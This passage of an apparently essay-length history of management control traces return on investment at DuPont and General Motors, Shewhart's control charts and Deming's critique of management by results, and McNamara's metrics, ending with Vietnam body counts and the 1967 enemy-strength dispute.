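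Historians criticized the book heavily, though several prominent accounting theorists quickly agreed with its conclusions about American practice. Boyns and Edwards rejected the pattern of rise and fall for Britain. The post-war growth that Fleischman and colleagues found does not fit easily with a decline that began in the 1920s. Both accounts could be partly right, since a technique can spread to more companies while its reports become less useful to each of them.

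Not all companies abandoned variance reports after this criticism. In *Stability and Change in Management Accounting*, Quinn, Flood and Lynch studied an Irish manufacturer that still used standard costing and found that its accounting routines were stable but could change. This study of one fairly traditional company can't show how common such reports are now, or whether managers act on them.

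## 1914 to the 1950s: control by financial figures at DuPont and General Motors

Standard costs showed a superior whether a factory had spent more than it should have, but not whether the company should have put its money into that factory rather than another. The directors of a company with several unrelated products needed to know the latter, and DuPont, an explosives manufacturer, was becoming such a company in the 1910s as it moved into lacquers, plastics and dyes.

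Taylor's ideas had already reached DuPont's factories. According to *Industrial Engineering at Du Pont*, the general manager, Hamilton Barksdale, read *The Principles of Scientific Management*, and in the spring of 1911 the company formed an "Efficiency Division" for its explosives plants. Barksdale recruited his cousin Donaldson Brown, an electrical engineer who was selling explosives for DuPont, to work as an analyst.

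### Brown's formula

In 1914, as assistant treasurer and with no formal training in finance, Brown combined a business's earnings, working capital and plant into a single measure, according to Hagley's *The Father of ROI* (2015), an article from the library that holds his papers. Quartz dates an early version to 1912. The measure was return on investment, and Brown wrote it as a product:

return on investment = (sales / investment) × (profit / sales)

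Turnover is sales divided by investment, or the dollars of sales that each dollar of capital brings in over a year. Profit margin is profit divided by sales. Multiplying the two cancels out sales and leaves profit divided by investment, but Brown kept them separate because each leads to different questions.

Imagine a paint division and a dye division, each with $10 million of capital:

| | Paint | Dyes |
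|---|---|---|
| Sales | $20 million | $5 million |
| Profit | $1 million | $1 million |
| Turnover | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Profit margin | 5% | 20% |
| Return on investment | 10% | 10% |

Paint sells in large volume at a low margin, while dyes sell slowly at a high margin. If costs rise by 1% of sales in both divisions, the return on investment falls from 10% to 8% in paint but only to 9.5% in dyes. A head office would therefore want a tighter threshold for costs in paint than in dyes.

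Suppose the return on paint falls to 8%. If the margin has gone from 5% to 4%, the head office should ask about prices and costs. If the margin is unchanged, the investment must have grown to $12.5 million for the same sales, and it should ask about inventories or plant. Brown divided turnover and margin into smaller components in the same way, with a standard for each, so that an executive could trace a poor return to, say, selling expenses.

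At first, DuPont's top managers kept these figures largely to themselves. In *Managing by Remote Control*, the accounting historian H. Thomas Johnson (1991) found that in the decade before 1920 they had monthly returns for every operating unit but seem never to have set return targets for the managers of the explosives plants. Those managers had targets for direct costs, punctual delivery, quality, safety, and the physical quantities of labor, material and power they used. This changed in the early 1920s, when DuPont and General Motors reorganized into product divisions and top executives began to judge each division's manager by its return. Johnson considers this the first clear case of top managers using financial accounts to control their subordinates.

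### The chart room

In 1919, DuPont opened a room for large financial charts a few steps from the offices of its Executive Committee. Hagley's *The DuPont Company's Chart Room* (2015) describes charts of each business's sales, expenses, earnings, assets and return for the current year and ten years of history. Others gave the figures by month, with forecasts. Managers originally sat on rolling chairs and moved along a rack of hinged frames. Later the charts hung from a monorail, and staff rolled them in front of the committee.

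By 1950 there were 350 charts. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would have taken 29 hours, so the committee saw different ones at different meetings over the year. The chart room's supervisor presented them. After DuPont added tiered seating, department managers could also take part in the reviews.

The charts were closer to Taylor's condensed comparative summaries than to strict exception reports, because the committee saw ordinary results as well as unusual ones. Taylor, however, had wanted an assistant to mark the exceptions beforehand. At DuPont, an executive could find one by noticing that a line had departed from its ten-year course or from the forecast, and could then question the department manager, who might be in the same room. Because the committee saw the charts in rotation, a business could get into trouble between showings. DuPont used the room until the early 1970s,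 when its chief executive replaced it with printed booklets.

### General Motors and the inventories of 1920

DuPont also owned about a quarter of the voting stock of General Motors (GM). GM set its production levels 36% higher for 1920, and internal experts warned managers to keep inventories below $150 million. According to Old Cars Weekly's *GM survived 1920 despite flamboyant leadership*, inventories reached $168 million in April, $185 million in June and $209 million in October, by which time sales were sluggish. GM had a limit and figures showing a growing excess over it, but few people listened to the warnings. In 1921, it lost $38.6 million, its first annual loss, according to The Auto Channel.

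Brown moved to GM in 1921 as vice president of finance. In the following years the head office set up controls on inventories, cash, production and appropriations (money granted for new plant and equipment). Inventories came first. Divisions had been ordering materials far ahead to secure their supply, and GM limited these orders to three months in advance. DuPont already required a forecast of the return with each request for capital. Companies with this structure could ration capital among their divisions by return and remove managers whose results fell short, according to the Management And Accounting Web's summary of Johnson's earlier work.

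The car divisions also had to forecast their sales every month, and GM checked these forecasts against reports that dealers sent in every ten days, listing their stocks, actual sales and expected sales. Suppose that a division forecasts 30,000 sales for the month and ships 10,000 cars to dealers in the first ten days, but customers buy only 8,000. The division's shipments are on plan, so a report of shipments would contain no exception. The dealers' reports would show 2,000 extra cars in stock, and the division could cut production before the surplus reached 6,000 at the end of the month. Because the dealers were outside the division, the head office did not have to rely on the division's own view of its market.

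### Pricing at a standard volume

A car company's profit depends heavily on how many cars people buy, which a division manager controls only in part. Brown's solution was to choose a standard volume, the output on which a division would base its costs, and a target for the average return over several years. GM then worked backward to the price:

price = variable cost per car + (fixed costs + target return × investment) / standard volume

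A division with $100 million of capital and a target return of 20% needs a profit of $20 million. If its fixed costs are $30 million, its variable costs are $600 per car and its standard volume is 100,000 cars, its price is $600 + ($30 million + $20 million) / 100,000 = $1,100. If the division recalculated the price in a slump, when it could sell only 80,000 cars, it would get $1,225, and would be raising its price while demand was falling.

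The same calculation shows what profit to expect at any other volume. Here are two years with the price and the investment unchanged:

| | Slump | Boom |
|---|---|---|
| Cars sold | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Profit expected at this volume | $10 million | $30 million |
| Actual profit | $8 million | $26 million |
| Effect of volume, compared with a standard year | −$10 million | +$10 million |
| Effect of efficiency | −$2 million | −$4 million |
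| Return on investment | 8% | 26% |

An executive who saw only the last row would question the manager about the slump and leave him alone in the boom, when he wasted twice as much. The $4 million wasted in the boom would be a missed exception. The example applies Harrison's analysis of the pickling department to an entire business.

### Decentralized operation with coordinated control

Alfred Sloan, who became GM's president in 1923, wanted permanent control over the corporation without taking decisions away from the divisions, a problem he described as a paradox. In a passage from *My Years with General Motors*, reprinted in *How Sloan built cars and value at General Motors* (CFO, 1999), he wrote that given a way to judge results, "we could safely leave the prosecution of those operations to the men in charge". Management by exception rests on the same reasoning, but Sloan applied it to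 subordinates who ran businesses such as Buick and Chevrolet.

Each division manager sent in a monthly report of his total results. The central finance office put the figures on a standard form to measure the division's return, and the manager received a copy. For some years, the form also gave his division's rank within the corporation. Top executives studied these reports constantly, and if the results were unsatisfactory, Sloan or another executive discussed corrective action with the manager. On visits to the divisions, Sloan carried a little black book of past and forecast figures for each. He wrote that the figures "did not give automatic answers" and only exposed the facts that executives needed to make a judgment.

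The system depended on comparable and honest accounts. GM standardized its classification of accounts in 1921 and issued a common accounting manual in 1923. It also made each division's comptroller, the head of its accounts, responsible to the corporation's comptroller as well as to the division manager. A manager who wanted to make his figures look better than they were would therefore need help from someone who also reported to the corporation's comptroller.

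Brown set the standards for manufacturing and commercial expense by adjusting past performance for future plans. These standards had the same weakness as the past averages that Taylor distrusted, because a division that had always been wasteful could meet a standard based on its own history. Ranking the divisions would expose some of this waste, but not waste common to all of them.

Ranking also gave managers a reason to turn down good investments, as Andrew Sawers points out in his commentary on Sloan's text in The CFO. If a division earns $25 million on $100 million and capital costs the company 10%, a $20 million project that earns 15% is worthwhile, but it would lower the division's return from 25% to 23.3%, and perhaps its rank. Brown made the general point in 1924, when he wrote that management should seek the highest rate of return consistent with the volume the market would take,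 not the highest possible rate.

### What GM achieved, and how it was really run

GM made $53 million on sales of $464 million in 1922, and $1.19 billion on sales of $12.4 billion in 1955, according to the Archbridge Institute's *The Greatest Businessman in American History*. Its profit margin fell from 11.4% to 9.6%, so the growth in profit came from volume, as Brown had recommended. Other companies adopted his formula, including Ford after the Second World War. It is hard to say how much of GM's success came from its financial controls, since rising incomes also helped it sell larger and more profitable cars after the war.

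The historian Alfred Chandler made GM a leading example of the multidivisional company. In his account, as in Sloan's, headquarters planned for the long term and allocated money, while division managers made the daily operating decisions. The separation was meant to keep executives out of matters they did not understand and to keep division managers from steering money to their own units. The two accounts are not independent evidence, because Chandler worked as a research assistant on Sloan's book.

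The sociologist Robert Freeland, in *The Struggle for Control of the Modern Corporation*, tested this story against internal memos from the government's 1949 antitrust suit and the business papers of GM and DuPont executives. He found that the textbook structure existed only briefly in the 1920s. Top executives soon mixed planning with operations and brought division managers into decisions on policy and investment. His chapter *Creating Corporate Order* (2000) explains that DuPont's representatives opposed this and blocked formal changes in the 1920s, so the executives used informal practices instead.

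In his memoir, Sloan called such departures exceptions to the rule. But in a 1945 letter, he praised a committee on which all five car divisions were directly represented, and said he could not conceive of a more scientific arrangement. That committee approved policy, authorized spending and reviewed the divisions' performance. Between September 1933 and January 1934, however, he had abruptly given up on including the divisions in planning, according to Freeland's *Administrative Centralization of the M-form, 1934–1941*.

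The memos undermine the idea that GM's head office managed the divisions by reading monthly figures and stepping in when a return was poor. For long periods, executives also learned about the divisions by planning with the people who ran them. This gave them a second source of information, like the one Karl Deutsch thought every filter needed. Freeland himself explains the joint planning as a way to secure the managers' consent. Managers were more willing to carry out a policy they had helped to make, and orders and bonuses could not guarantee that willingness.

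He goes further and links GM's decline to 1958, when it adopted the textbook structure and excluded division managers from planning. The preceding years had been among its most profitable, although *Consent as an Organizational Weapon* (2000), another of his chapters, describes a company "at war with itself", with the finance staff in New York against the operating side in Detroit. He has strong evidence of how GM was organized but weaker evidence of why it declined. By his own account, GM began losing buyers of economy cars to foreign companies in the mid-1950s, before the reorganization. In *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (2014), Helper and Henderson discuss several other possible causes, including GM's treatment of suppliers and workers as interchangeable and its belief that well-defined financial criteria were enough to make decisions.

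### What the head office could not see in the figures

A division could sometimes improve its return in ways that harmed the company. Johnson describes how managers after the 1950s raised their reported profits by producing goods they couldn't sell. This worked because, under the rules of financial reporting, accountants spread fixed factory costs over everything the factory makes, and only the share belonging to the goods sold counts against that year's profit.

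Suppose the division in the pricing example sells 80,000 cars in a slump, with all costs at standard. If it builds only those 80,000, it earns $10 million, a return of 10%. If it builds 120,000, a third of the $30 million of fixed costs stays in inventory with the unsold cars, and the profit doubles to $20 million. The unsold cars add $34 million to the investment, but the return still rises to about 15%. An executive who looked only at the return would think the manager had handled the slump well. The problem would show up in turnover, one of the two parts of Brown's formula, which falls from 0.88 to 0.66.

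Other problems showed up in the return. Chevrolet's return reportedly dropped from 55.4% in 1964 to 10.3% in 1969. No executive could have overlooked that drop, but he could not have told from the figure alone whether the cause lay in the cars, the factories or the new relationship between Chevrolet and headquarters.

Return on investment was least useful for noticing customers GM had never had. Economy cars brought in only a tiny fraction of its profits, so losing their buyers to Volkswagen and others hardly affected the figures, and GM was slow to respond. After the 1973 oil embargo, many more Americans wanted small cars, and GM's sales and profits fell sharply.

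## 1924 to the 1990s: Shewhart's control charts and Deming's case against management by results

By the 1920s accountants could split a variance into price and quantity, but they had no method for deciding how large it had to be before a superior should investigate it. Many companies eventually settled on 10% of the standard. Koehler (1967), in *An Evaluation of Conventional and Statistical Methods of Accounting Variance Control*, cites a form that the National Association of Accountants suggested in 1952, on which the first entry under "reason for variance" was "No reason, variance less than 10 per cent". Koehler also checked some forty accounting textbooks, and none listed chance as a reason for a variance.

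### Shewhart's two kinds of causes

The physicist Walter Shewhart had started to deal with chance much earlier, while working on the inspection of telephone equipment. According to the U.S. standards agency NIST, he issued the memorandum containing the first control chart on May 16, 1924. Hunter's *The First Control Chart* reprints the memorandum, in which Shewhart offers his supervisor a new form of inspection report that would show at a glance whether changes in the percentage of defective apparatus were significant.

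Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, explained the reasoning with an exercise in which a person writes the letter *a* many times and tries to make every one the same. Nobody can do it, because the paper is a little rough, the pencil lead is uneven, and many other small influences affect the writing. But each person's *a*'s vary within a range particular to that person, and a reader can tell them from somebody else's.

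Shewhart called these small, ever-present influences chance causes. He called any other cause "assignable" if somebody could find and remove it, as with a faulty batch of material. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming, who spread Shewhart's ideas, later renamed the two kinds common and special causes.

Shewhart defined a process as controlled when past experience allows people to predict, within limits, how it will vary in the future. Accountants usually used the word "control" to mean making results conform to a plan. A factory that turns out about 20% defective goods every month is in control by Shewhart's definition, even if its managers find that rate unacceptable.

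### How to build a control chart

A control chart plots readings in time order around a center line, which is their average. Its limits are three standard deviations (a measure of the readings' usual scatter) above and below the line. Only a reading outside the limits is a signal to look for a special cause. If the readings follow a bell curve, about one in 370 will fall outside the limits by chance.

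For a share of defective items, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the average share and n is the number of items inspected. Shewhart gave a year of monthly figures for two kinds of apparatus:

| | Apparatus A | Apparatus B |
|---|---|---|
| Items inspected in an average month | 483 | 149 |
| Average share defective | 1.09% | 0.95% |
| Upper limit | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Worst month | 3.01% (15 of 498) | 3.03% (3 of 99) |
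| Months outside the limits | 2 | 0 |

For A, the standard deviation is √(0.0109 × 0.9891/483), or 0.47%, so the upper limit, three standard deviations above the average of 1.09%, is 2.5%. Both lower limits are below zero, so they don't apply. The two worst months had almost identical defect rates, but only A's was a signal, because the other's 3 defects in 99 items could easily be bad luck. If inspectors had reported every month that differed from the average by more than 10%, they would have reported 22 of the 24 months.

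For measurements such as electrical resistance, Shewhart grouped readings in the order they were taken, usually in fours, and plotted each group's average. He estimated the scatter from the differences within each group, since the scatter of the whole set includes the shifts that the chart should detect. In 204 readings of a new insulating material, the standard deviation was about 328 megohms by his method and 465 for the whole set. The larger figure would have made the control limits about 40% wider.

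Several of the insulation averages fell outside the narrower limits. The researchers found and removed causes, and the next series of averages stayed inside. They kept searching and found no more causes. This is better evidence for the chart than a list of successful searches, because it also tests whether the chart is right when it gives no signal.

Control limits that are too tight lead to searches for trouble that does not exist, and limits that are too wide leave real trouble undetected. Shewhart accepted that the best balance would differ from one measure to another, but he wanted a single rule that people could use almost everywhere. He chose three standard deviations, a number he did not derive from theory but wrote that experience supported. Theory does offer some protection against false alarms, since for any distribution no more than one reading in nine can lie beyond three standard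 deviations.

Shewhart's production evidence covered about thirty items that the telephone system made in very large numbers. In 1923 and 1924, 68% of them were in control and the average defect rate was 1.4%. By late 1926, after engineers had found and removed special causes, 84% were in control and the average defect rate was 0.8%. There was no comparison group, so other improvements at the factories could explain some of the change.

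### The chart against a 10% rule

A 10% threshold is strict for some measures and lax for others, depending on how much they normally vary. The table compares it with three-sigma limits (sigma is the standard deviation) for two costs, one with a sigma of 8% of its standard cost and the other with a sigma of 2%. It assumes that both costs follow a bell curve.

| Normal scatter | What has happened | Chance that the 10% rule reports it | Chance that three-sigma limits report it |
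|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Nothing | 21% | 0.27% |
| 8% | Lasting rise of 10% | 51% | 4% |
| 2% | Nothing | Almost zero | 0.27% |
| 2% | Lasting rise of 6% | 2% | 50% |

A superior who uses the 10% rule will investigate the volatile cost for no reason one month in five. He will take an average of 44 months to notice a real rise of 6% in the steady cost, while the chart will take an average of two. Koehler repeats an example of the same problem from a 1961 textbook. A company that budgets $10,000 for snow removal and spends $20,000 may have had a bad winter. If it budgets $100,000 for fire insurance and spends $110,000, somebody should probably ask why, although the overrun is only 10%.

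The second row shows the chart's drawback. The limits for the volatile cost are 24% either side of the standard, so a lasting rise of 10% would go unreported for an average of 25 months. Plotting averages of four readings halves the scatter and raises the chance of detection to 31% for each average, but the superior must wait for four readings before each point. A rise that is small compared with the scatter is hard to detect quickly by any method, even if it matters. The 10% rule reports it sooner only because it also reports so many other variations.

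### The funnel experiment

Deming thought managers did harm when they reacted to common causes as if they were special causes. He called this tampering, and demonstrated it by dropping marbles through a funnel onto a target. The marbles scatter around the target even if the aim is perfect. Quality America's *Tampering Effects and Diagnosis* quotes Deming's four rules from 1986 for aiming the funnel. Under the first, the funnel stays fixed over the target, and under the second, the operator moves it after each drop to compensate for the last miss.

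The second rule seems sensible, but it makes the results worse. Let e₁ be the random error of the first drop and e₂ that of the second. If the first marble lands 3 cm to the right (e₁ = 3), the operator moves the funnel 3 cm to the left. If the next random error is 1 cm to the right (e₂ = 1), the marble lands 2 cm to the left of the target. In general, each marble lands at

eₖ − eₖ₋₁,

which is its own random error minus the previous one. The two errors are independent, so their variances (here the statistical measure, the square of the standard deviation) add up, and the result has twice the variance of a fixed funnel. Advantive's *Statistical Process Control 101* puts this as a doubling of the "variation", but the typical miss grows by only about 41%, the square root of two being 1.41.

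Under the other two rules, the variance grows with every drop, without limit, and by the 25th the typical miss is five times that of a fixed funnel. Under the third rule, the operator sets the funnel as far from the target as the last marble landed, but on the opposite side, and the marbles swing from side to side more and more widely. Under the fourth, he sets it over the spot where the last marble came to rest, and the marbles wander away from the target. A company that sets each year's budget at last year's spending is following the fourth rule. The clerk in Emerson's example, who judged each month's costs by the month before, was doing roughly the same.

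The funnel is a special case, however, because each random error disappears before the next drop. In many processes errors persist, and if a furnace's temperature drifts upward and stays there, leaving the controls alone is the wrong response. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, pointed out that correction rarely increases the variance in the continuous process industries, which had used active control for decades with excellent results. GM's ten-day dealer reports also dealt with a persistent problem, since unsold cars stay in stock until somebody cuts production. A manager therefore needs to know whether last month's miss will carry over before correcting for it.

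### The red beads and management by results

Deming's other demonstration used a box of several thousand beads, about a fifth of them red. Volunteers dipped a paddle with 50 holes into the box, and each red bead they drew counted as a defect. Deming, playing the foreman, praised the volunteers who drew few red beads and scolded or dismissed those who drew many.

The average draw contains 10 red beads, with a standard deviation of 2.8, so the control limits allow anything from 2 to 18. Among six workers, the best and worst will typically differ by about seven beads on any one draw, so the foreman will always have somebody to praise and somebody to blame. A rule that reported every draw more than 10% from the average would report about 60% of them. Reshef explains in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* that the process was stable, that all of the variation came from the system,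 and that each worker could come out above or below average at any time. Only the people who supplied the beads could reduce the number of red ones.

This is the core of Deming's case against management by results, the practice of judging people by their figures and reacting to each one. He estimated that 94% of troubles belonged to the system and were therefore management's responsibility, a figure that *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation* repeats. He based the estimate on experience rather than a count, so the exact number deserves little weight.

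Deming also objected to numerical goals. Suppose the foreman sets a goal of no more than five red beads. An honest worker will meet it in about 5% of draws, however hard he tries. If his job depends on meeting the goal, he can miscount the beads or distort the system, for example by holding back a bad draw until the next day's count. Deming argued that goals beyond a system's capacity would lead to this kind of behavior, though subordinates had other reasons for it as well.

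The red bead demonstration shows what happens when workers have no influence on the result, but not how common that is. Real workers differ in skill and effort, and a chart can help identify differences too large to be due to chance. But the demonstration does rule out drawing conclusions about a worker from a single figure or from his rank in one month.

### The accountants' answer

Accountants who took up Shewhart's idea in the 1960s complained that a control chart left out money. As *Rules for Investigating Cost Variances* put it, quality control procedures did not explicitly consider the cost of an investigation or the benefit of finding and correcting the cause. Harold Bierman, Lawrence Fouraker and Robert Jaedicke had proposed a rule in 1961 that did. Let C be the cost of an investigation, L the loss the company will suffer if there is a cause and nobody corrects it, and P the probability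 that the variance arose from chance alone. The company should investigate when

L × (1 − P) > C.

In an example by Bierman that Koehler reproduces, a department has a budget of $10,000 with a standard deviation of $6,000, and it spends $13,000. An investigation costs $40. Bierman assumed that the overspending would continue for four years, which makes L about $9,000 at an interest rate of 10%, and calculated P as 0.62. The expected loss is $9,000 × 0.38 = $3,420, so the company should investigate. A control chart would have put the upper limit at $28,000, and the overspending would not have been flagged. Limits based only on scatter can be much too wide when an investigation costs little and a missed problem costs a lot.

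Koehler found several flaws in this method, the most serious in how P was calculated. The rule requires the probability that chance caused the variance, but the three men calculated the share of chance overruns that are at least as large as the one observed. Koehler credits Leo McMenimen, who wrote a master's thesis, with an example that shows the difference. In a company where things go wrong only by chance, the calculation might give P = 0.3 for a variance. The formula would then imply a 70% probability of a special cause, although the true probability is zero.

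The correct probability depends on how often special causes occur. Suppose a cost has a normal scatter of 5%, and that in one month out of twenty something raises it by 10%. This month it is 10% over standard. Only 4.5% of chance overruns are that large, so the 1961 calculation gives a 95% probability of a special cause. Bayes' rule, which also takes account of how rare such causes are, gives

0.05 × 1 / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.135) = 28%,

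where 0.135 is the likelihood of a 10% overrun under chance alone, relative to its likelihood when something has gone wrong. If an investigation costs $100 and the loss would be $300, the expected loss is $286 by the first method and $84 by the second. The company would investigate in one case and not in the other.

Koehler compared the 10% rule with several statistical ones on 1,000 imaginary jobs, in which fifty butchers each cut up twenty cows. The standard was 245 minutes per cow. The 10% rule set the upper limit at about 270 minutes, and most of the statistical rules set it near 260 for a single job. The statistical rules generally cost less, counting both the investigations and the losses from undetected causes. Koehler made up the jobs and their causes, so the test shows that the rules can work when somebody knows all the probabilities.

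His example is more troubling for summary reports. The average time for all 1,000 jobs was 251 minutes, only 2.4% over the standard of 245, so a manager who used a 10% or even a 5% threshold would have seen nothing wrong, even though 40% of the jobs had a special cause. If only chance had affected the times, the average of so many jobs would almost certainly have stayed within a minute of 245. A threshold for a total therefore has to be much tighter than one for a single job.

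Later writers made the models more realistic but harder to use. Some let evidence accumulate over several periods. The thesis *An evaluation of alternative cost variance investigation models* added the option of a partial investigation. Kaplan surveyed the field in *Significance and Investigation of Cost Variances* (1975), twelve years before he co-wrote *Relevance Lost*.

*A Simulation Analysis of Alternative Cost Variance Investigation Models* (Magee, 1976) concluded that a manager who cares about all costs could well prefer a simpler rule, and that the choice would depend on how the company evaluated and rewarded him. *Cost Control with Imperfect Parameter Knowledge* (Magee, 1977) noted that users seldom know the quantities the models require, particularly the average cost when something has gone wrong, and proposed a model in which the manager also learns about the process from an investigation.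 A bibliography by Martin lists a 1984 review of such models titled "Solutions in search of a problem".

### Refutation or repair

The control chart can be read as a repair to management by exception. Shewhart wrote in his preface that industry tries to reduce everything possible to routines that need minimal human effort, and that results outside the limits indicate that a routine has broken down. He proposed his first chart as a better report, and a signal on it nearly fits Lewis's later definition of an exception. In the workshop with 200 jobs a day and a scatter of 5%, three-sigma limits would cut the false alarms from nine a day to about one every two days.

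Deming's argument counts against management by exception. If most trouble comes from common causes, it stays within the control limits and never triggers an exception. Managers who wait for exceptions will spend their time on a small part of the trouble and neglect the larger part, which only they can fix. Shewhart's apparatus B, for example, could have gone on averaging 0.95% defective for years without a single signal.

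Shewhart's own figures suggest that the share of trouble due to special causes depends on the state of the process. The share of defective telephone items fell by about two-fifths while engineers were removing special causes, more than one would expect if 94% of trouble always came from the system. Once engineers have removed the special causes they can find, the remaining variation comes from common causes, and Deming's argument becomes much stronger.

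Deming wrote in *Probability as a Basis for Action* that the purpose of any statistical investigation is action, and the two kinds of cause call for action by different people. Someone close to the work can usually look for a special cause, so a superior can leave that job to them. Reducing common-cause variation, or improving a stable but poor average, may mean buying different material or redesigning the product, which requires the superior's authority. It also requires the complete series of readings, because a list of exceptions doesn't contain the average. DuPont's chart room gave executives something like this series, but without limits showing which movements to ignore.

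## 1946 to 1975: Ford and the Pentagon under Robert McNamara

During the Second World War, Robert McNamara served in Statistical Control, an Army Air Forces office that tracked aircraft, crews and spare parts and used the figures for planning. In 1946 Henry Ford II hired him and nine other officers as a group to work at Ford Motor Company, where they were later nicknamed the "Whiz Kids". According to Chaco Canyon, a consultant's newsletter, their job was to install modern planning and management control, with an emphasis on measurement that McNamara later brought to the Defense Department.

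The Ford Motor Company was losing money in 1946, and its managers knew little about its costs. The new finance staff supplied budgets and cost figures to the head office, much as Donaldson Brown's staff had done at General Motors. It is hard to say how much this helped Ford recover, because the company also recruited experienced executives from outside and Americans were eager to buy cars after the war. McNamara became Ford's president in November 1960 and left weeks later to become President Kennedy's Secretary of Defense.

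### Budgeting by purpose

Before 1961, each armed service largely drew up its own budget, under headings such as personnel and construction. McNamara's staff regrouped the spending into programs by purpose and projected the costs several years ahead. The Navy's missile submarines and the Air Force's land-based missiles now fell into the same program, since both existed to deter a nuclear attack. His systems analysts then compared the alternatives by cost and expected result.

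Suppose $1 billion buys either 100 missiles on land or 60 on submarines, and 40 of the land missiles or 50 of the submarine missiles would survive a surprise attack. The submarines are the better purchase because each surviving missile costs $20 million at sea and $25 million on land, even though the same money buys more missiles on land.

Alain Enthoven, who ran the Systems Analysis office, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith defended the method in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?* They argued that it let the Secretary decide by explicit criteria of the national interest instead of settling a bargain among the services. This is a good defense for questions like the one about missiles, where people agree on the purpose and can estimate the results. The estimate of 50 survivors might be wrong, but the Air Force could see it and challenge it. In Vietnam, officials did not agree on the purpose.

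### Counting the enemy dead

The war in Vietnam had no front line, so the American headquarters there, Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), could not follow its progress on a map as commanders in the Second World War had, and it needed other measures. Daddis (2009), in *No Sure Victory*, traces how the Army chose them. In February 1966 McNamara and the Secretary of State gave General William Westmoreland, MACV's commander, a list of goals for the year. One was to inflict losses on the enemy as fast as it could put new men into the field. Officials called this the "crossover point", and they needed a count of the enemy dead to tell whether they had reached it.

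Combat units counted the enemy dead themselves. MACV's rules defined a confirmed kill as a counted body, either of a man of fighting age or of another person known to have carried arms. Soldiers rarely marked the bodies, so two units could count the same one. When artillery left too little to count, officers sometimes accepted canteens instead. Because a man of fighting age did not need to have carried a weapon, units could easily report a dead civilian as an enemy soldier.

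Officers had a lot to gain from a high count. They usually held a field command for only six or twelve months (Askonas 2017, *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*), and winning over a village took much longer. The 25th Infantry Division ran a "Best of the Pack" contest that gave a platoon ten points for each possible enemy body and deducted 500 for each American killed. A platoon that lost one man could make up the points by claiming fifty bodies. General Frederick Weyand, who commanded the division for part of the war, later said that he neither knew its body count nor cared much about it, according to HistoryNet.

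A low count, however, brought unwelcome attention. Enthoven and Smith wrote that "there were no penalties for overstating enemy losses", whereas an understatement could lead to sharp questions about American casualties. In effect, superiors reacted only to counts that were too low. McNamara added to this pressure in October 1966, when he visited a division and expressed displeasure that its count was lower than another unit's. *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) repeats a conversation that Kinnard said he had overheard. A colonel told a senior general that the Viet Cong, the southern communist forces, were getting harder to find. The general replied, "Well, brigade commanders aren't."

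Even without such pressure, the count affected what commanders thought of their own work. One brigade commander in the 9th Infantry Division noticed that his count was low and reviewed his tactics, intelligence and security. He concluded that his battalions were protecting the local area and that the enemy was avoiding them, so the low count was a false alarm and perhaps a sign of success.

Analysts disagreed about how inflated the totals were. McNamara's Systems Analysis office estimated that enemy deaths were 29% below MACV's figure for 1966 and 34% below it for 1967. Its analysts could not tell whether the cause was double counting, dishonesty or the inclusion of civilians. Askonas thinks the total was off by no more than 15 or 20%, because artillery and bombing caused the largest share of the deaths, and he believes those assessments were more careful. Daddis gives reasons to doubt this,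 including an officer's account of trying to count scattered remains after an artillery strike.

Some results from the field were suspicious enough for a superior to notice without any special study. In Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy dead but only 748 captured weapons, or about fifteen bodies per weapon. Survivors may have carried off some of the weapons, but a gap that large should have led superiors to ask how many of the dead were civilians. The division's commander, Julian Ewell, was later promoted.

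### Kinnard's survey of the generals

Kinnard was MACV's chief of operations analysis in 1966 and 1967 and became a political scientist after retiring from the Army. In 1974 he sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held combat commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, promising them anonymity. Frank Jones of the U.S. Army War College gives the response rate as 64%, while a description of the book at World of Books gives 67%, so between 111 and 116 generals replied. Kinnard also interviewed twenty of them.

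Of those who replied, 61% said the body counts were "often inflated", and 55% said the kill ratio, which compares enemy with American deaths, was a misleading way to estimate progress. One general called the false reporting a blot on the Army's honor.

The survey recorded opinions up to nine years after the events and can't show how much the counts were inflated. A third of the generals did not answer. Kinnard's obituary quotes him as saying that 61% thought the count "grossly exaggerated", which is stronger wording than the questionnaire used. But these men had commanded the units that produced the counts, so most of them were admitting a fault in their own organizations, which makes their answers more convincing than the same criticism from an outsider.

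### How many enemies were left

The crossover point depends on the difference between two large numbers, so a moderate error in either can reverse the conclusion. Suppose MACV reports 10,000 enemy dead in a month while the enemy adds 8,000 men. The enemy force appears to have shrunk by 2,000. If the true number of dead is 29% lower, or 7,100, the force has grown by 900.

MACV's own estimates should have been a warning. In August 1966 it put enemy strength at 282,000, up 52,000 from January, although it had reported 57,000 enemy deaths in the first half of the year. Either the enemy was replacing its losses easily or the earlier estimate had been too low.

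In September 1967 MACV and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tried to agree on an estimate of communist strength in South Vietnam. Charlie Company's *Order of Battle*, a veterans' site, reports that the CIA thought there could be as many as 430,000 guerrillas, irregulars and political organizers, while MACV's intelligence staff insisted on no more than 300,000. Much of the disagreement was about whether to count part-time guerrillas, local militias and political organizers.

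The choice of categories also affected the meaning of the body count. The count included dead part-time guerrillas even if MACV left them out of its estimate of enemy strength. A loss of 100,000 men would be a third of a force of 300,000 but less than a quarter of one of 430,000.

MACV's staff had an interest in a low number, because a higher one would make the previous two years look like a failure. *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, by the former CIA officer Harold Ford, covers the dispute. On September 10 George Carver, the CIA director's special assistant for Vietnam, reported that Westmoreland had given an instruction "tantamount to direct order" that the total must not exceed 300,000, apparently for fear of criticism in the press. Carver was inferring this, and he represented the CIA in the negotiation with MACV, though the agency soon largely accepted MACV's approach.

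Sam Adams, a former CIA analyst, made the accusation public in a 1975 magazine article. After CBS broadcast a similar accusation in a documentary, Westmoreland sued the network for $120 million. He withdrew the suit before the jury reached a verdict, but the historian Edwin Moïse, who later wrote about the dispute at length in a book, says the trial of 1984 and 1985 brought out a huge amount of information.

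### The Hamlet Evaluation System

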